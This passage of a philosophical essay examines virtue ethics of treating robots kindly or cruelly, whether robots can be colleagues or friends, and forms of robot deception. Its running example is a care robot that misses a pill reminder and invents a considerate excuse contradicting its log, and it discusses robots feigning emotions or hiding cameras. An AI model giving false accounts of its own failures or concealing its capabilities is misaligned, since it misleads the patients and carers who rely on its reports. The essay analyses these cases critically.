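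The second defence concerns practical wisdom, which in Aristotle's ethics includes understanding the world well enough to act well in it. Sparrow holds that every virtue requires practical wisdom and that vices do not. A wise person knows that a robot cannot benefit from being patted. Sparrow allows exceptions for someone who reasonably mistakes a robot for a real dog, and for someone who winces when another person kicks a robot dog, if the reaction comes from concern for dogs.

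Coeckelbergh replies that vice requires knowledge too, because to do wrong deliberately, people have to know how to do it and why it is wrong. He also thinks that if people are quicker to condemn than to praise, they should change, because praise helps others become virtuous. He doubts that false beliefs always ruin virtue, since someone with a generally kind disposition does not lose it by being wrong about one robot.

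His point about knowledge weakens Sparrow's second defence. The man who enjoys beating a robot knows it feels nothing, so he too is responding to a representation. If he can still be cruel, Sparrow cannot rule out kindness to a robot just because it is a response to a representation. Sparrow therefore needs the first defence, that virtue depends more on success than vice does. That is plausible for helping people, since help is meant to do them good. But Sparrow also admits that kindness to a robot is some evidence of a kind disposition, which makes the asymmetry smaller than it first appears.

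In *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) tested whether other people share Sparrow's intuition. They assigned 146 US adults to one of ten levels of behaviour, from very bad to very good. Each participant read four short stories about someone's treatment of a robot and rated that person's virtues from 1 to 10. Ratings averaged about 3.1 for the worst behaviour and 7.9 for the best, almost equally far from the midpoint of 5.5. The researchers concluded that people praised kindness as much as they condemned cruelty.

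This counts against Sparrow's impression that his intuition is fairly common, but the study relied on a weak measure. The researchers used three questions about how permissible each act was, both to choose the stories and to analyse the ratings, and in the final sample the three answers hardly agreed with one another (a reliability of 0.29, where a value near 1 means close agreement). It is also hard to know whether the kindest and cruellest stories were equally extreme. Sparrow is mainly defending a claim about how people ought to judge, which a survey cannot refute.

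### Practising kindness on a machine

Coeckelbergh's more constructive argument treats virtue as a habit that people acquire by practice, like a skill. Pilots gain real skill in flight simulators, and a person could likewise practise kindness on a robot in order to be kind to people later. Coeckelbergh even suggests that this person is really exercising kindness, just as the pilot is really training. Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2020), in *Sympathy for Dolores*, also combine virtue with indirect concern for robots. They deny that robots have rights, but argue that people should give them another form of moral consideration because of what relationships with robots offer humans.

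In a good simulator, however, mistakes have consequences. If a trainee pilot climbs too steeply, the simulated aircraft stalls. A care robot that answers every remark with the same warmth would not teach anyone that a joke was hurtful or that an offer of help was patronising. It could teach a child to say "please" and "thank you", which is useful, but much of kindness is noticing what another person needs. A robot that complained when people were thoughtless might teach more, provided its complaints resembled those of real people.

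Coeckelbergh thinks that virtue without consequences means very little, and he doubts that anyone could call a completely isolated person virtuous. His position is therefore more demanding than Sparrow's. If kindness to robots is valuable as training, it has to carry over to people at least sometimes, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### Does the treatment of robots affect the treatment of people?

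To test directly whether abusing robots changes how people treat each other, researchers could have some people abuse a robot for several weeks while others used it normally. They could then compare how both groups treated a stranger who did not know which group they had been in. There is very little direct evidence of this kind. Ethics boards may not approve experiments that require people to abuse a robot, and volunteers who know that researchers are watching are unlikely to start bullying one on their own.

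People abuse robots outside laboratories. A drunk man attacked a security robot in a car park in Mountain View, California. *Abusing a robot won't hurt it*, an article on the University of Melbourne's website, mentions a study in which some children verbally abused, kicked and punched a service robot in a shopping mall when their parents were not there. Such cases don't show that abusing robots makes anyone crueller, because children who punch robots may already have been rough with other children.

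Most studies of rudeness have not measured later conduct. *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024) reports what 24 participants thought of people being rude to a rude robot. Twenty generally disapproved. Some said that bystanders would think badly of the person, and one warned that rudeness would become "a common behavior for you if you do it often enough". Twelve also found it understandable to some extent, for example because robots have no feelings. The answers about bystanders and habit are predictions, which may or may not be true.

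In an online experiment, 140 people watched a video of a man talking to an Amazon Echo smart speaker. Those who saw him be rude to it reported more empathy with the device than those who saw him speak neutrally. Watching one rude exchange therefore did not make viewers indifferent, but the experiment did not test how daily rudeness to a device affects the rude person or the people around them.

Far more research exists on films, games and pornography, but it has not produced agreement. According to Sparrow, many social psychologists and some feminists think that representations of violence and sexism make people more violent and sexist, while many scholars of games and culture see little or no evidence of this. These scholars point out that such media have no clear effect on national rates of violent or sexual crime. But national crime rates could miss a small effect on a few people, and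 they don't measure the ordinary unkindness that matters most for care robots.

Even a firm result about violent video games might not apply to robots. Science Focus' *Robots are already with us* notes that people who play Grand Theft Auto generally don't run people over in real life. It also reports that people respond differently to robots with bodies than to characters on a screen, partly because they react strongly to physical movement. The article raises the possibility that hitting a robot is a harmless outlet for aggression. Sparrow points out that people who defend such outlets also believe that robots change behaviour. They disagree with Darling only about whether the change is for better or worse.

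He adds that researchers who promote robots as teachers rely on a similar belief, since they expect children to use what they learn from robots in other settings. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks robots can teach kindness but not cruelty. But a child can learn French verbs from a robot without picking up its manners, so success in teaching wouldn't show that behavior towards robots carries over to people.

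Humanlike machines may also affect how people see one another, even if nobody mistreats the machines. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes work by Hye-young Kim and colleagues, who proposed that people mentally group emotionally humanlike AI with humans. People still think the AI has less of a mind than a person, so grouping the two could make real people seem less human. If so, being polite to the care robot would not prevent the effect, and might strengthen it by making the robot seem more like a person.

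### If there is no effect on conduct

If careful studies found that people who abuse robots treat other people just as everyone else does, Darling's argument would fail, and so would Coeckelbergh's suggestion that robots can train people to be kind. Gerdes could still say that the abuser's character had become worse, but it would be hard to take this seriously as a danger if it never affected how he treated anyone.

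Nyholm's argument would still hold because he objects to what the treatment expresses. Sparrow's would too, because the man who beats the black robot butler shows a racist attitude as he does it. People would also still have reasons not to break a robot that belongs to someone else or that someone has grown fond of.

But the remaining duties would be weaker. If abusing robots made people violent, there would be a case for strong social pressure against it, and perhaps for laws. If the abuse only expresses something ugly, we have a reason to criticise the abuser and to behave differently ourselves. It is much less clear that we have a reason to stop him by force, or that anyone else has a reason to give up something important.

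### Insulting, hitting and switching off the care robot

When the woman finds out about the missed pill and calls her robot a useless piece of junk, she does nothing worse than people who swear at printers. But if she spent her evenings humiliating it because she liked to hear it apologise in a hurt voice, Sparrow could call her behaviour cruel, even if she was charming to everyone else. The woman might answer that it was only a game, and that actors and novelists also imagine cruelty. That defence is stronger if she is interested in the story than if she just enjoys hearing the robot apologise.

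What the woman says to the robot also matters. Suppose she tells it, in front of a visiting nurse, that carers are all lazy and stupid. The nurse is insulted even though the robot is not, and Nyholm's argument explains why. The robot does a carer's job and speaks like one, so contempt for it can easily be contempt for carers.

The simpler reason for the son to stop kicking the robot is that he might break it, and his mother relies on it to remind her to take her medicine. Whether the kick also reflects badly on him depends on why he does it. Thumping a jammed wheel is not cruel, but kicking the robot again to make it cry out might be. Sparrow (2023), in *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?*, discusses a young woman in Brisbane who kicked a dog-shaped robot in the head on a night out. He calls her impulse "quintessentially human" and suggests that some hostility to robots may even be healthy in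 a democracy when the authorities use them to spy on people, but that reason doesn't apply to the mother's robot.

The robot's shape also affects the strength of Nyholm's call for restraint. Kicking a robot that looks like a lamp resembles an attack on furniture, but the call is much stronger when the robot has a human face and raises its hands to protect it, because the same kick then resembles an assault.

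Switching the robot off needs the least justification. The woman may want to sleep, save electricity or listen to the radio in peace, and none of this expresses contempt for anyone. An off switch gives her complete control over something that talks like a person, which worries Nyholm, but he also thinks that losing control of such a machine could be unsafe. If the robot begs her not to press the switch, she may prefer to let it finish its sentence. Sparrow would see no virtue in that, while Coeckelbergh might see it as good practice, but it takes only a few seconds. If the robot is giving wrong doses, respect for humanity and the wish to be a kind person are not reasons to leave it on.

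## Can a robot be a colleague or a friend if its agency is only apparent?

Soldiers have held military funerals for "fallen" robots and given them medals. In *Feeling with a robot*, a bomb-disposal technician called Brady recalls naming his robot Elly and coaxing it along from the controls. He says that such robots are almost part of the family. *Can a Robot Be a Good Colleague?* (Nyholm and Smids, 2020) asks whether it is a mistake to treat robots this way. Such a mistake could be dangerous, since anecdotal evidence suggests that soldiers who empathise with a robot may risk their safety to save it.

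Colleagues, friends and lovers expect different things from one another. A robot that only appears to have aims and feelings may be able to meet only some of these expectations.

### What a good colleague does

Nyholm and Smids think robots can already do much of what people want from a colleague. The Ethics Blog, from Uppsala University, paraphrases their criteria, which they do not present as complete. A good colleague:

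- works well with others towards a goal
- makes conversation and keeps the mood pleasant
- shows respect and does not bully anyone
- helps when someone needs it
- learns and develops along with the others
- turns up and is reliable
- adjusts to how others are feeling and shares their values about the work
- perhaps socialises a little

Suppose a nurse visits the woman with the care robot three mornings a week. The robot can tell the nurse which pills the woman has taken, chat while the nurse changes a dressing, and learn to have the blood pressure readings ready. It also will not bully the nurse. Nyholm and Smids admit that socialising is harder for a robot, but many good colleagues don't socialise after work.

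The missed reminder counts against the robot's reliability, but the cause was poor engineering, not a lack of feelings. Its invented excuse is a more serious failing in a colleague, because a nurse has to trust what others tell her about a missed dose. Shared values are the most doubtful item on the list. The robot can consistently put the patient's safety first, but it is unclear whether it values her safety or only behaves as if it did.

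Most of these criteria concern how someone behaves in particular situations at work. Nyholm and Smids argue that this makes it easier for a robot to be a good colleague than a good friend or partner, whose inner life matters more to us. A nurse, for example, can work happily beside someone for years without learning what he privately thinks of her.

Employers already hire people for apparent friendliness. In a blog post, Pär Segerdahl describes a grocery shop manager who advertised for someone who "likes people", with the quotation marks in the advertisement. The manager wanted friendly behaviour and did not much mind whether the employee really liked people. Segerdahl worries about what happens when such behaviour becomes so common that people forget the quotation marks.

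Staff and patients on a Finnish hospital ward quickly responded socially to the robot Välkky. *Välkky's voyage on to a hospital ward* reports that they waved back at it and laughed when it seemed to dance. When it raised its arms, patients said it was angry. But one patient who chatted with it also asked what tasks it could do and whether it could give out medication, which are questions about a machine's uses. Workers may not want a robot as a full colleague, judging by the main finding of the interview study *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*.

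### What people get from their colleagues

Bieber and Unruh (2025), in *The Potential and Limitations of Artificial Colleagues*, reject Nyholm and Smids's conclusion. They identify six benefits that an individual gets from having colleagues: solidarity, recognition, emotional support, appreciation, shared experience and shared achievement. They think shared achievement is the only one that robots and other AI systems can come close to providing. For example, a nurse and a robot might together keep the woman well enough to stay at home when neither could alone.

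Recognition, for example, would be missing. If the nurse calms a frightened patient and a fellow nurse says "that was well done", the praise means something because the fellow nurse has been in the same position and knows how hard it is. A robot could work out from records that most patients like this one stay upset for an hour. Its compliment might be accurate and even welcome, but the robot would not understand the work from experience.

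Bieber and Unruh also argue that solidarity often involves sacrifice. A colleague who stays late to help puts aside her own plans, while a robot has none because designers and operators set its overall goals. But a colleague with an empty afternoon gives up very little by helping, and she still shows solidarity if she makes the other person's problem her own. Their stronger argument is that the robot doesn't care about anything, so it cannot come to care about the nurse's problem.

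They suggest that a sniffer dog may offer its handler more emotional support than an artificial colleague can, because a dog's experience of life is closer to ours. Köhler compared robots to police dogs to show who is responsible for the robots, but robots and dogs are less alike as companions.

Nyholm has since moved some way towards this position. According to Bieber and Unruh, he argued in 2023 that robots cannot show solidarity, and in 2024 that they could be good colleagues "to a certain degree, and perhaps only a very limited degree". Bieber and Unruh accept that being a good colleague comes in degrees, but they think there is a limit to how good a colleague a robot can become, whereas an unsupportive human could still become supportive. The two sides now disagree mainly about what "good colleague" means. The nurse could truthfully say both that the robot does its share of the work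 well and that she misses having someone to complain to.

A robot may also not qualify as a colleague at all, good or bad. *Rethinking Remote Work, Automated Technologies, Meaningful Work and the Future of Work* takes the philosophers Monika Betzler and Jörg Löschke to require that colleagues have equal status, do the same work and share a purpose or an institution. On this reading, a doctoral student is not a senior lecturer's colleague, and a robot would hardly be anyone's colleague. But the definition that Bieber and Unruh quote joins these conditions with "and/or", so meeting some of them may be enough. A robot that does part of the nurse's work for the same care provider might then come close to being a colleague, although the definition was written for people.

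Relationships between colleagues also matter outside the workplace. Bieber and Unruh argue that working with people of different backgrounds teaches compromise and gives citizens some sense of belonging together. Someone might practise negotiating with a robot, but she would not be getting to know a fellow citizen. Bieber and Unruh therefore think policy should give strict priority to relationships among human colleagues. If a care home replaced one of its two night nurses with a robot, what the remaining nurse had lost would matter more than how pleasant the robot was.

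### Why love requires more

Nyholm and Frank are more cautious about love. In *From Sex Robots to Love Robots* (2017), they argue that mutual love between a human and a robot is possible in principle but hard to achieve, and they sketch a "job description" that a robot would have to meet.

Love depends more on what the other person feels than work does. A man who learns that a friendly colleague has always found him boring may be hurt, but he can go on working with her. If he learns that his wife has felt nothing for him in twenty years, he has lost most of what he thought he had, even if she was never unkind.

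Lovers also care about each other as particular people. If the manufacturer erased the care robot's memory and sold it to a stranger, it would be just as attentive to him by the next evening. Engineers could program a robot to respond to only one owner, but that would be a weak substitute for commitment, since a partner's decision to stay means something partly because she could leave.

Some critics fear that sex robots will spread the attitude that people are objects to be used. Nyholm and Frank suggest that a robot capable of mutual love might ease this worry. But if a robot could really love its owner, it would be much harder to defend the owner's right to buy it, order it about and sell it again.

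### Danaher's case for robot friends

Friendship seems to require less than romantic love and more than working together. Aristotle distinguished friends who are useful to each other, friends who enjoy each other's company, and friends who value each other for their characters and wish each other well for their own sake. We can fairly easily think of a robot as useful or entertaining company. Danaher argues in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* that a robot could also meet the more demanding standard of the third and best kind, a virtue friend.

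Bieber and Unruh describe Danaher's view that such friends share values and concern for each other, are authentic with each other, are equals, and spend time together in varied ways. One objection is that a robot only fakes concern. Danaher replies with his ethical behaviourism, arguing that people infer a human friend's concern from "certain consistent performances" and that a robot could perform just as consistently.

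If a neighbour asked about the woman's sister every week for a year, remembered the anniversary of her husband's death, and warned her when a caller seemed to be a scammer, she would be sure that he was her friend. On Danaher's view, she would have similar evidence that the care robot was her friend if it did the same things.

Equality is harder to achieve. The woman can switch the robot off or sell it, and it has no similar power over her. Their conversations are also nearly always about her life, because the robot has little of its own to talk about. A more independent robot with more to do could narrow these gaps, though its owner might not want one.

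Danaher also makes a more modest claim, which is much easier to accept. Even if robots cannot be virtue friends, he thinks they can play other valuable parts in a person's friendships. The robot might remind the woman to ring her sister, for instance.

### Does a friend have to care?

According to Nyholm and his co-authors, Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that a relationship is meaningful only if both sides can feel affection and concern for each other. On this view, the robot's consistency does not make the relationship meaningful, because the robot feels no concern.

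Bieber and Unruh support this with the film *The Truman Show*, in which a man discovers that his friends are actors. He has reason to be angry even if they played their parts flawlessly. People want their friends to care about them, and someone who only acts as if they care is simulating friendship. Nyholm similarly says that we value our friends largely for their attitudes towards us.

The comparison with actors is not quite fair to robots. An actor who pretends to be fond of Truman has a life outside the show, where he may find Truman boring, and he has chosen to lie. The care robot has no private opinion of the woman that differs from what it tells her, so it could not betray her as Truman's friends betrayed him.

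The robot is not secretly indifferent to the woman, because indifference requires a point of view from which other things matter more, and the robot has no such point of view. But this also means that if she wants someone to be glad that she is alive, an honest machine cannot satisfy that wish any better than a dishonest one. She cannot check whether her neighbour is glad either, but Smids's reasons for trusting a dog's yelp over a robot dog's are also reasons to trust the neighbour's signs of gladness.

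In *Social robots and the risks to reciprocity* (2022), Aimee van Wynsberghe denies that a robot can take part in reciprocity. Many roboticists want robots to seem to return what people give them, because people like reciprocity. Van Wynsberghe draws on care ethics, which starts from people's dependence on one another, and describes reciprocity as mutual care between individuals and as a foundation of a just society.

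Her argument is especially important for someone who receives a lot of care. The woman's neighbour might bring her shopping and ask for advice about his roses, so she helps him too. She can do nothing for the robot, because nothing is good for it. It could ask for her advice, but the advice would not help it with anything it cared about. Danaher himself has warned that people who rely on relationships with robots may do less in the world and passively receive benefits.

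People might still call a robot a friend without being wrong about what it is. Ruby Jean Hornsby uses the term "quasi-friendship" and distinguishes two kinds of user. In Hornsby's view, someone who believes the robot is her friend is deluded, while someone who knows it is not, but imagines that it is, is playing a game of friendship. The second case resembles Clark and Fischer's account of robots as depictions. An ElliQ user who calls the robot her friend may mean either of these, or something in between, such as that its company does her good, and it would be unkind to correct her before finding out which.

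### Between a person and a thing

Several philosophers think people should stop trying to decide whether a social robot is a person or a thing. Nyholm and his co-authors describe the difficulty of classifying it as a conceptual disruption, meaning that either no existing concept fits or two conflicting ones seem to fit about equally well. People perceive the robot as in some sense alive while knowing that it is not.

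Coeckelbergh has described robots as quasi-others, or quasi-social others. The description fits the way the woman says "good morning, dear" to the robot, almost as she would to a person, without implying that anyone is there to hear her. It also explains why "it is only an appliance" seems wrong to her. But "quasi" leaves unclear how far the likeness goes, for example whether she may rely on the robot to keep a secret. Coeckelbergh himself later called the term dangerously indeterminate.

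Anna Strasser proposes a category between tools and full social agents, in which partners can act together even though one contributes much less. For example, an adult and a two-year-old can tidy up toys together although only the adult has a plan. If the nurse and the robot work together in a similar way, she can treat it as more than a thermometer without expecting it to understand why the work matters. Köhler would object that the toddler, unlike the robot, is on her way to becoming a full partner. This middle category is therefore useful only if it has its own rules about what people may expect, such as that the human partner always checks the dose.

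Johanna Seibt goes further by breaking social interactions into parts. She examines interactions in which one partner lacks some of the capacities people normally bring, and the different ways a robot can simulate what is missing. For example, the care robot really does detect the woman, turn to her and wait for an answer when it greets her. But when it says that it is pleased to see her, it only displays the outward signs of pleasure. The question of whether this is a real greeting therefore has no single answer and doesn't need one.

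This approach is the most helpful of the three because it can show exactly where a problem lies. In the case of the missed pill, the robot's apology had every outward part but no connection to the cause of the failure, and the woman needed that connection. Seibt has called the building of social robots "socio-cultural engineering" because a machine that takes part in greetings and apologies may change what people expect from them.

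Comparing robots to pets and treasured possessions is another way to avoid classing them simply as persons or things. In *Are friends electric?*, Prescott and Robillard (2020) compare people's bonds with robots to their bonds with other people, animals and objects. A person can be deeply attached to a dead father's watch without believing that it has feelings. A robot resembles the watch in lacking feelings and a pet in being responsive, but it differs from both in being able to talk.

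### Two arguments from Ubuntu

Wareham uses the Ubuntu idea of becoming a person through others to argue that robots could become persons too. Cindy Friedman also starts from Ubuntu but reaches a conclusion much less favorable to robots.

Friedman argues that being biologically human is only a beginning. People become "fully human" by becoming morally better, and they do this through relationships in which they depend on each other and show qualities such as solidarity, reciprocity and a concern for equality. A robot cannot fully take part in such a relationship, so nobody can become fully human through relationships with robots alone. If robots crowd out other people, their owners will have fewer chances to develop their character.

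The two arguments are partly about different things, since Wareham asks what a robot can become and Friedman asks what happens to the humans around it. Someone could accept Friedman's warning and still let Wareham call a robot a person. But Friedman's account of personhood creates a difficulty for Wareham. If a person is someone who has grown in solidarity and concern for others, then a newcomer welcomed by a community must also respond by becoming more considerate. Wareham could point out that communities welcome babies long before they can show concern for anyone. But babies usually learn to, partly because they are welcomed. A robot that only improved its imitation of concern would not become a person in Friedman's sense.

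*Artefacts of Change* explains how a bond with a humanoid robot could leave someone with too little practice at compromise. Some writers, including David Levy, recommend robots as perfect partners because buyers could choose their features and have them programmed to satisfy every need. A person with such a partner never has to compromise on, for example, where to spend Christmas. The worry is that someone who has not learned to compromise will treat other people worse. This is a prediction, and it is less plausible for the woman with the care robot, who has had eighty years of practice, than for a child who grows up with a robot.

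### Living with a robot for years

How long people stay attached to a robot matters because an attachment that ends when the novelty wears off would not be much of a friendship. *The robot that stayed* studied a small group of families who still had a social robot after it stopped serving its original purpose. Some cleaned it regularly, gave it a name plaque or said goodnight to it, and one family said they would "feel wrong" throwing it out.

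These families no longer kept the robot because it was useful, so their attachment must have had another source. The researchers compare such robots to heirlooms and meaningful toys, which gain moral weight through years of shared history. That comparison better supports the view that a robot can be precious to a family than Danaher's view that it can be a friend, since people also show affection for toys, for example by saying goodnight to teddy bears. A study of families who kept their robots also leaves out those who threw theirs away after a month, who could tell us a great deal.

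The number of robots given out, such as New York's free ElliQs, is also weak evidence of friendship, because it doesn't measure how many people found company in the robots or still wanted that company two years later.

Some users of the chatbot app Replika have become so attached that the philosophers Nick Munn and Dan Weijers suggest its makers may have a duty not to delete it. Their attachment shows that conversation alone can produce strong bonds, but not whether a talking robot would produce stronger or weaker ones. A chatbot has no body and people can carry it everywhere on a phone, while a robot stays in the home, where it moves about and may have work to do.

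For older people, the most important thing to measure is probably contact with other human beings. Nyholm and his co-authors cite the concern that care robots could reduce this contact, which lowers stress and helps to prevent cognitive decline. Researchers could record visits and phone calls for several months before a robot arrives and for a year or two afterwards, and compare them with those of similar people still on a waiting list. If a woman's daughter used to ring every evening and now rings only on Sundays, the woman has lost a lot of human contact in exchange for the robot's good company. If the robot has prompted her to start ringing her sister again, she has benefited whether or not it is her friend.

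## Should designers make robots look like agents?

Companies that make care robots decide whether the robots have faces, say "I", and object to being switched off. These choices affect how much agency owners attribute to their robots and how much they rely on them. Some designers think a robot works better when it seems to act on its own aims. Critics think such a robot also misleads people, though they disagree about when this counts as deception.

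### What an agentic appearance is good for

People who work beside a robot need to know what it will do next. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Anca Dragan and colleagues compared different ways for a robot to move during a shared task. People worked with it more fluently when its movements were planned to make its goal clear than when they were planned to match what people expected. A robot doesn't need a face to move this way. People who see a goal in such movements need not be mistaken, at least in Dennett's sense of a goal, because seeing one helps them predict where the robot will reach.

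Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, discusses a broader defence by Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, who regard emotional expressions as a way to coordinate behaviour. If a robot frowns because it has not caught a sentence, the speaker repeats it, so the frown works whether or not the robot is puzzled. A sorrowful voice after a missed reminder is harder to defend in this way. It may mainly stop the woman from complaining, which helps the company more than it helps her.

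The strongest evidence that agent-like design helps people comes from therapy. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) criticise deceptive robots in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, but they accept that robot pets such as Paro can improve the health and well-being of vulnerable people, and cite a randomised trial. Quartz's *Robots will probably help care for you when you're old* quotes a practitioner who has often seen people stroke a crying Paro and tell it not to cry. She thinks it gives them something to look after, which a plain box could hardly do. Lemaignan and colleagues, who are sceptical of most humanoids, agree that a humanlike form helps in robots for autistic children. These benefits are for particular people using robots built for them, so they don't show that other devices, such as pill reminders, work better with a face.

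### Trust, attachment and blame

Lemaignan and colleagues warn that people often trust a humanoid robot because of its gaze, tone and gestures, before anyone has shown that it is reliable. People who overrate a robot may stand too close to it or wait too long to step in when it malfunctions.

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues report that all 26 participants followed a guide robot during a simulated fire, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. The experiment shows that people can trust a robot too much, but the robot looked little like a person, and the experiment did not test whether a humanlike appearance causes such trust. To test that, researchers would have to run the same emergency with and without a face on the robot.

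Sharkey and Sharkey worry that families and institutions will give robots jobs that require understanding. A robot minding a child, for example, might not distinguish between scissors picked up for a craft project and scissors about to go into a toaster. Similarly, the woman's care robot can discuss her medicines so well that her daughter may assume it would notice if her mother dropped a pill.

Sharkey and Sharkey also worry that children will become attached to robots and that companies could use these bonds to sell things. They cite a study in which toddlers bonded with a robot over five months in a day-care centre. There is much less evidence of serious harm, partly because it would be unethical to leave babies in a robot's care as an experiment. Sharkey and Sharkey rely instead on research into neglected children in Romanian orphanages and baby monkeys raised with artificial mothers.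 Those cases show the damage done by severe deprivation, but they are weak evidence of what happens to a child who plays with a robot for an hour after school.

A robot that appears autonomous can also lead people to blame humans less, as Kim and Hinds found with their delivery robot. A designer who makes a robot look more independent may therefore make its failures harder to trace to the company.

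### Sparrow and Sparrow's objection

Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, accept that some older people may feel loved by a robot and be happier for it. They object that this happiness usually depends on a false belief, which they consider a minor moral failure because people have a duty to see the world as it is. More importantly, people want to be cared about, and merely believing that they are does not satisfy this wish. Sparrow and Sparrow compare the robot to the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary machine that gives its users a convincing illusion of a better life. Most people would refuse to exchange their real lives for it.

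A duty to see the world accurately seems harsh when applied to someone with dementia, who may be unable to do so. The argument about what people want is stronger, but it applies only if the comfort comes from a delusion. If Clark and Fischer are right that people play along with robots, someone may enjoy a robot's company without being deluded about it. Sparrow and Sparrow allow for this in a footnote, comparing it to having an interesting view from the window, but they doubt that it would do lasting good. The families who still said goodnight to a robot years after it had stopped being useful are some evidence against their doubt.

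Sparrow and Sparrow propose testing care robots for older people with a deliberative poll. A representative group of older people would question roboticists and their critics at length, then vote. The choice must not be between a robot and no carer, because the same money might pay for more human care. Sparrow and Sparrow expected the group to reject most of the roles that roboticists had proposed. An advantage of this test is that the voters would understand what the robot is.

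### Can a robot deceive if nobody intends it to?

The makers of Paro, a robot seal, did not intend anyone to mistake it for a living animal. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper conclude that using it involves no deception, because they think deception requires intentionally creating a false belief. Sharkey and Sharkey focus instead on the person who has the false belief. The viceroy butterfly escapes birds because it looks like the inedible monarch, although nobody planned the birds' mistake. Similarly, toy makers did not intend baby dolls to fool people with dementia, but some of these people give up their beds so the doll can sleep well.

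This definition makes deception very common. It covers a man who mistakes a coat stand for a burglar, even though the furniture maker has done nothing wrong. Sharkey and Sharkey avoid this problem by treating blame as a separate question. They think deception is wrong when it causes harm, and that developers and sellers share responsibility if they should have foreseen the harm. They also criticise sellers who exaggerate, for example by describing the toy robot Cozmo as having "real emotions".

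On this view, the care robot's manufacturer cannot excuse the story about not wanting to wake the woman by saying that nobody planned it. The manufacturer should have expected a language model without access to the log to make up explanations.

### Danaher's three kinds of deception

Danaher's definition requires that the robot give a signal, that the signal violate people's normal expectations about it, and that this serve an ulterior end, whether the robot's or someone else's. The care robot's excuse might not meet the last condition. If the manufacturer tuned the robot to keep customers content, the excuse serves that end. If the language model produced a likely sentence and nobody wanted this result, Danaher's definition may not apply, but Sharkey and Sharkey would still call it deception. Their definition is better for finding out who has been misled, but Danaher's is more useful for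 identifying whose interests the misleading signal serves.

He distinguishes three kinds of deception by what the signal is about:

- **External state deception** concerns the world outside the robot. For example, a diagnostic robot might exaggerate a patient's illness to sell treatment.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests that the robot has a capacity or inner state that it lacks, such as affection.
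- **Hidden state deception** conceals something the robot does have. For example, it might turn its eyes away while a concealed camera goes on filming.

Danaher considers hidden state deception the most serious kind and calls it a form of betrayal. He thinks most of what is called superficial state deception is not deception, which follows from his ethical behaviourism. On this view, a robot that always acts affectionately is not deceiving anyone about its affection, but one that acts affectionately and then harms its owner's interests may be a false friend.

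Anyone who agrees with Smids that a robot's design is also evidence will find Danaher's test too generous. But the care robot's excuse fails even that test, because it conflicts with the log. The excuse suggests a considerate decision that the robot never made, and it conceals a lost connection.

Most people seem to share his dislike of hidden cameras but not his tolerance of pretended feelings. In a study by Andres Rosero and colleagues, described in AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024), almost 500 people judged stories about robots in medical, cleaning and retail work. They disapproved most of a cleaning robot that filmed secretly, and more of a shop robot that pretended to be in pain than of a care robot that lied to a patient to spare her distress. According to Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, people tended to blame the developers or owners for unacceptable deceptions,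 especially hidden ones. But each kind of deception appeared in a different story, so people may have been reacting to the secret filming or the patient's grief rather than to the kind of deception.

Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023), in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, point out that human carers of patients with dementia also often need white lies or misdirection to provide necessary care, and ask whether robots should do the same. Danaher thinks the same rules should apply to humans and robots that mislead people about the outside world. In practice, however, a nurse can see how upset a patient is and decide whether the truth would be cruel at that moment, while a manufacturer sets a policy for thousands of patients it will never meet. Neither argument excuses the story about the missed pill, which did not spare the woman any distress and left her without information she needed.

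### Robots as stage magic

The software designer Bruce Tognazzini compared computer interfaces to stage magic in 1993. A magician plays a character with supernatural powers but doesn't claim to have them outside the theatre. Tognazzini thought designers could likewise create the illusion of a warm, intelligent computer, as long as users knew it was an illusion.

Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, likes the comparison but rejects the division between a magician who knows reality and spectators who see only an illusion. He argues that users help create the performance, together with the designers and the robot, as the woman does when she says good morning to her robot and waits for a reply. He therefore considers designers and users jointly responsible for it. He wants designers to leave users room to shape the performance, and he also asks who has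 the power to stage it, since others perform too, such as a company that wants the user's data.

He even says that when a robot's performance of emotion succeeds, the user experiences emotions and not the "appearance" of emotions. If others later deny that the emotions were real, he calls this a failed performance or a conflict between two stories. He then asks whether the performance is good for the people involved.

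This describes many friendly exchanges with robots well, but it works poorly for the missed pill. The woman says the robot let her sleep, while the engineer says it went offline. She can learn what to fix only from the engineer's story, so the two are not simply in conflict. Coeckelbergh could still condemn the performance for its consequences, but he needs the engineer's story to predict them.

Her share of the responsibility also depends on what she knows. People at a magic show have bought tickets and can leave. Sharkey and Sharkey point out that an audience familiar with robotics may enjoy looking for the trick, while young children and people with cognitive impairments may not know there is one. The woman knows she owns a robot, but nobody has told her that its explanations may be part of the show.

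### When somebody is operating the robot

People near a remotely operated robot may think they are alone with a machine when a person is watching. In October 2024, Tesla let guests at an event in California mingle with its Optimus humanoids, which chatted and served drinks. Bloomberg reported that employees had controlled some of the robots' abilities remotely, although the robots could walk without such help. One robot told a guest that a human was assisting it. Guests who did not ask could easily have thought the robots were holding the conversations on their own.

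In Danaher's terms, such a robot can mislead people both by seeming to have abilities it lacks and by concealing the person who supplies them. He recommends that people dealing with a robot ask whose motives its signals serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Cyrano writes love letters for the handsome Christian to send, and Roxane falls in love with the writer but thinks he is Christian.

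Remote operation also raises a difficulty for ethical behaviourism. A well-operated robot consistently behaves as if it thinks and cares, but the thinking and caring are done by an operator in another building. Observers might not discover this however long they watch the robot converse, so they need to know how it works.

The harm at a party is small, though investors and customers may overestimate what the company has built. Lemaignan and colleagues say that staged demonstrations, including those by researchers, can encourage the belief that general-purpose humanoids will arrive soon. The potential harm is greater in a home, where the woman might undress in front of a machine, though not a stranger, or shout something at it that she would never say to a person. Signal lights like NEO's would warn her if she knew what the colours meant.

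### Five design policies

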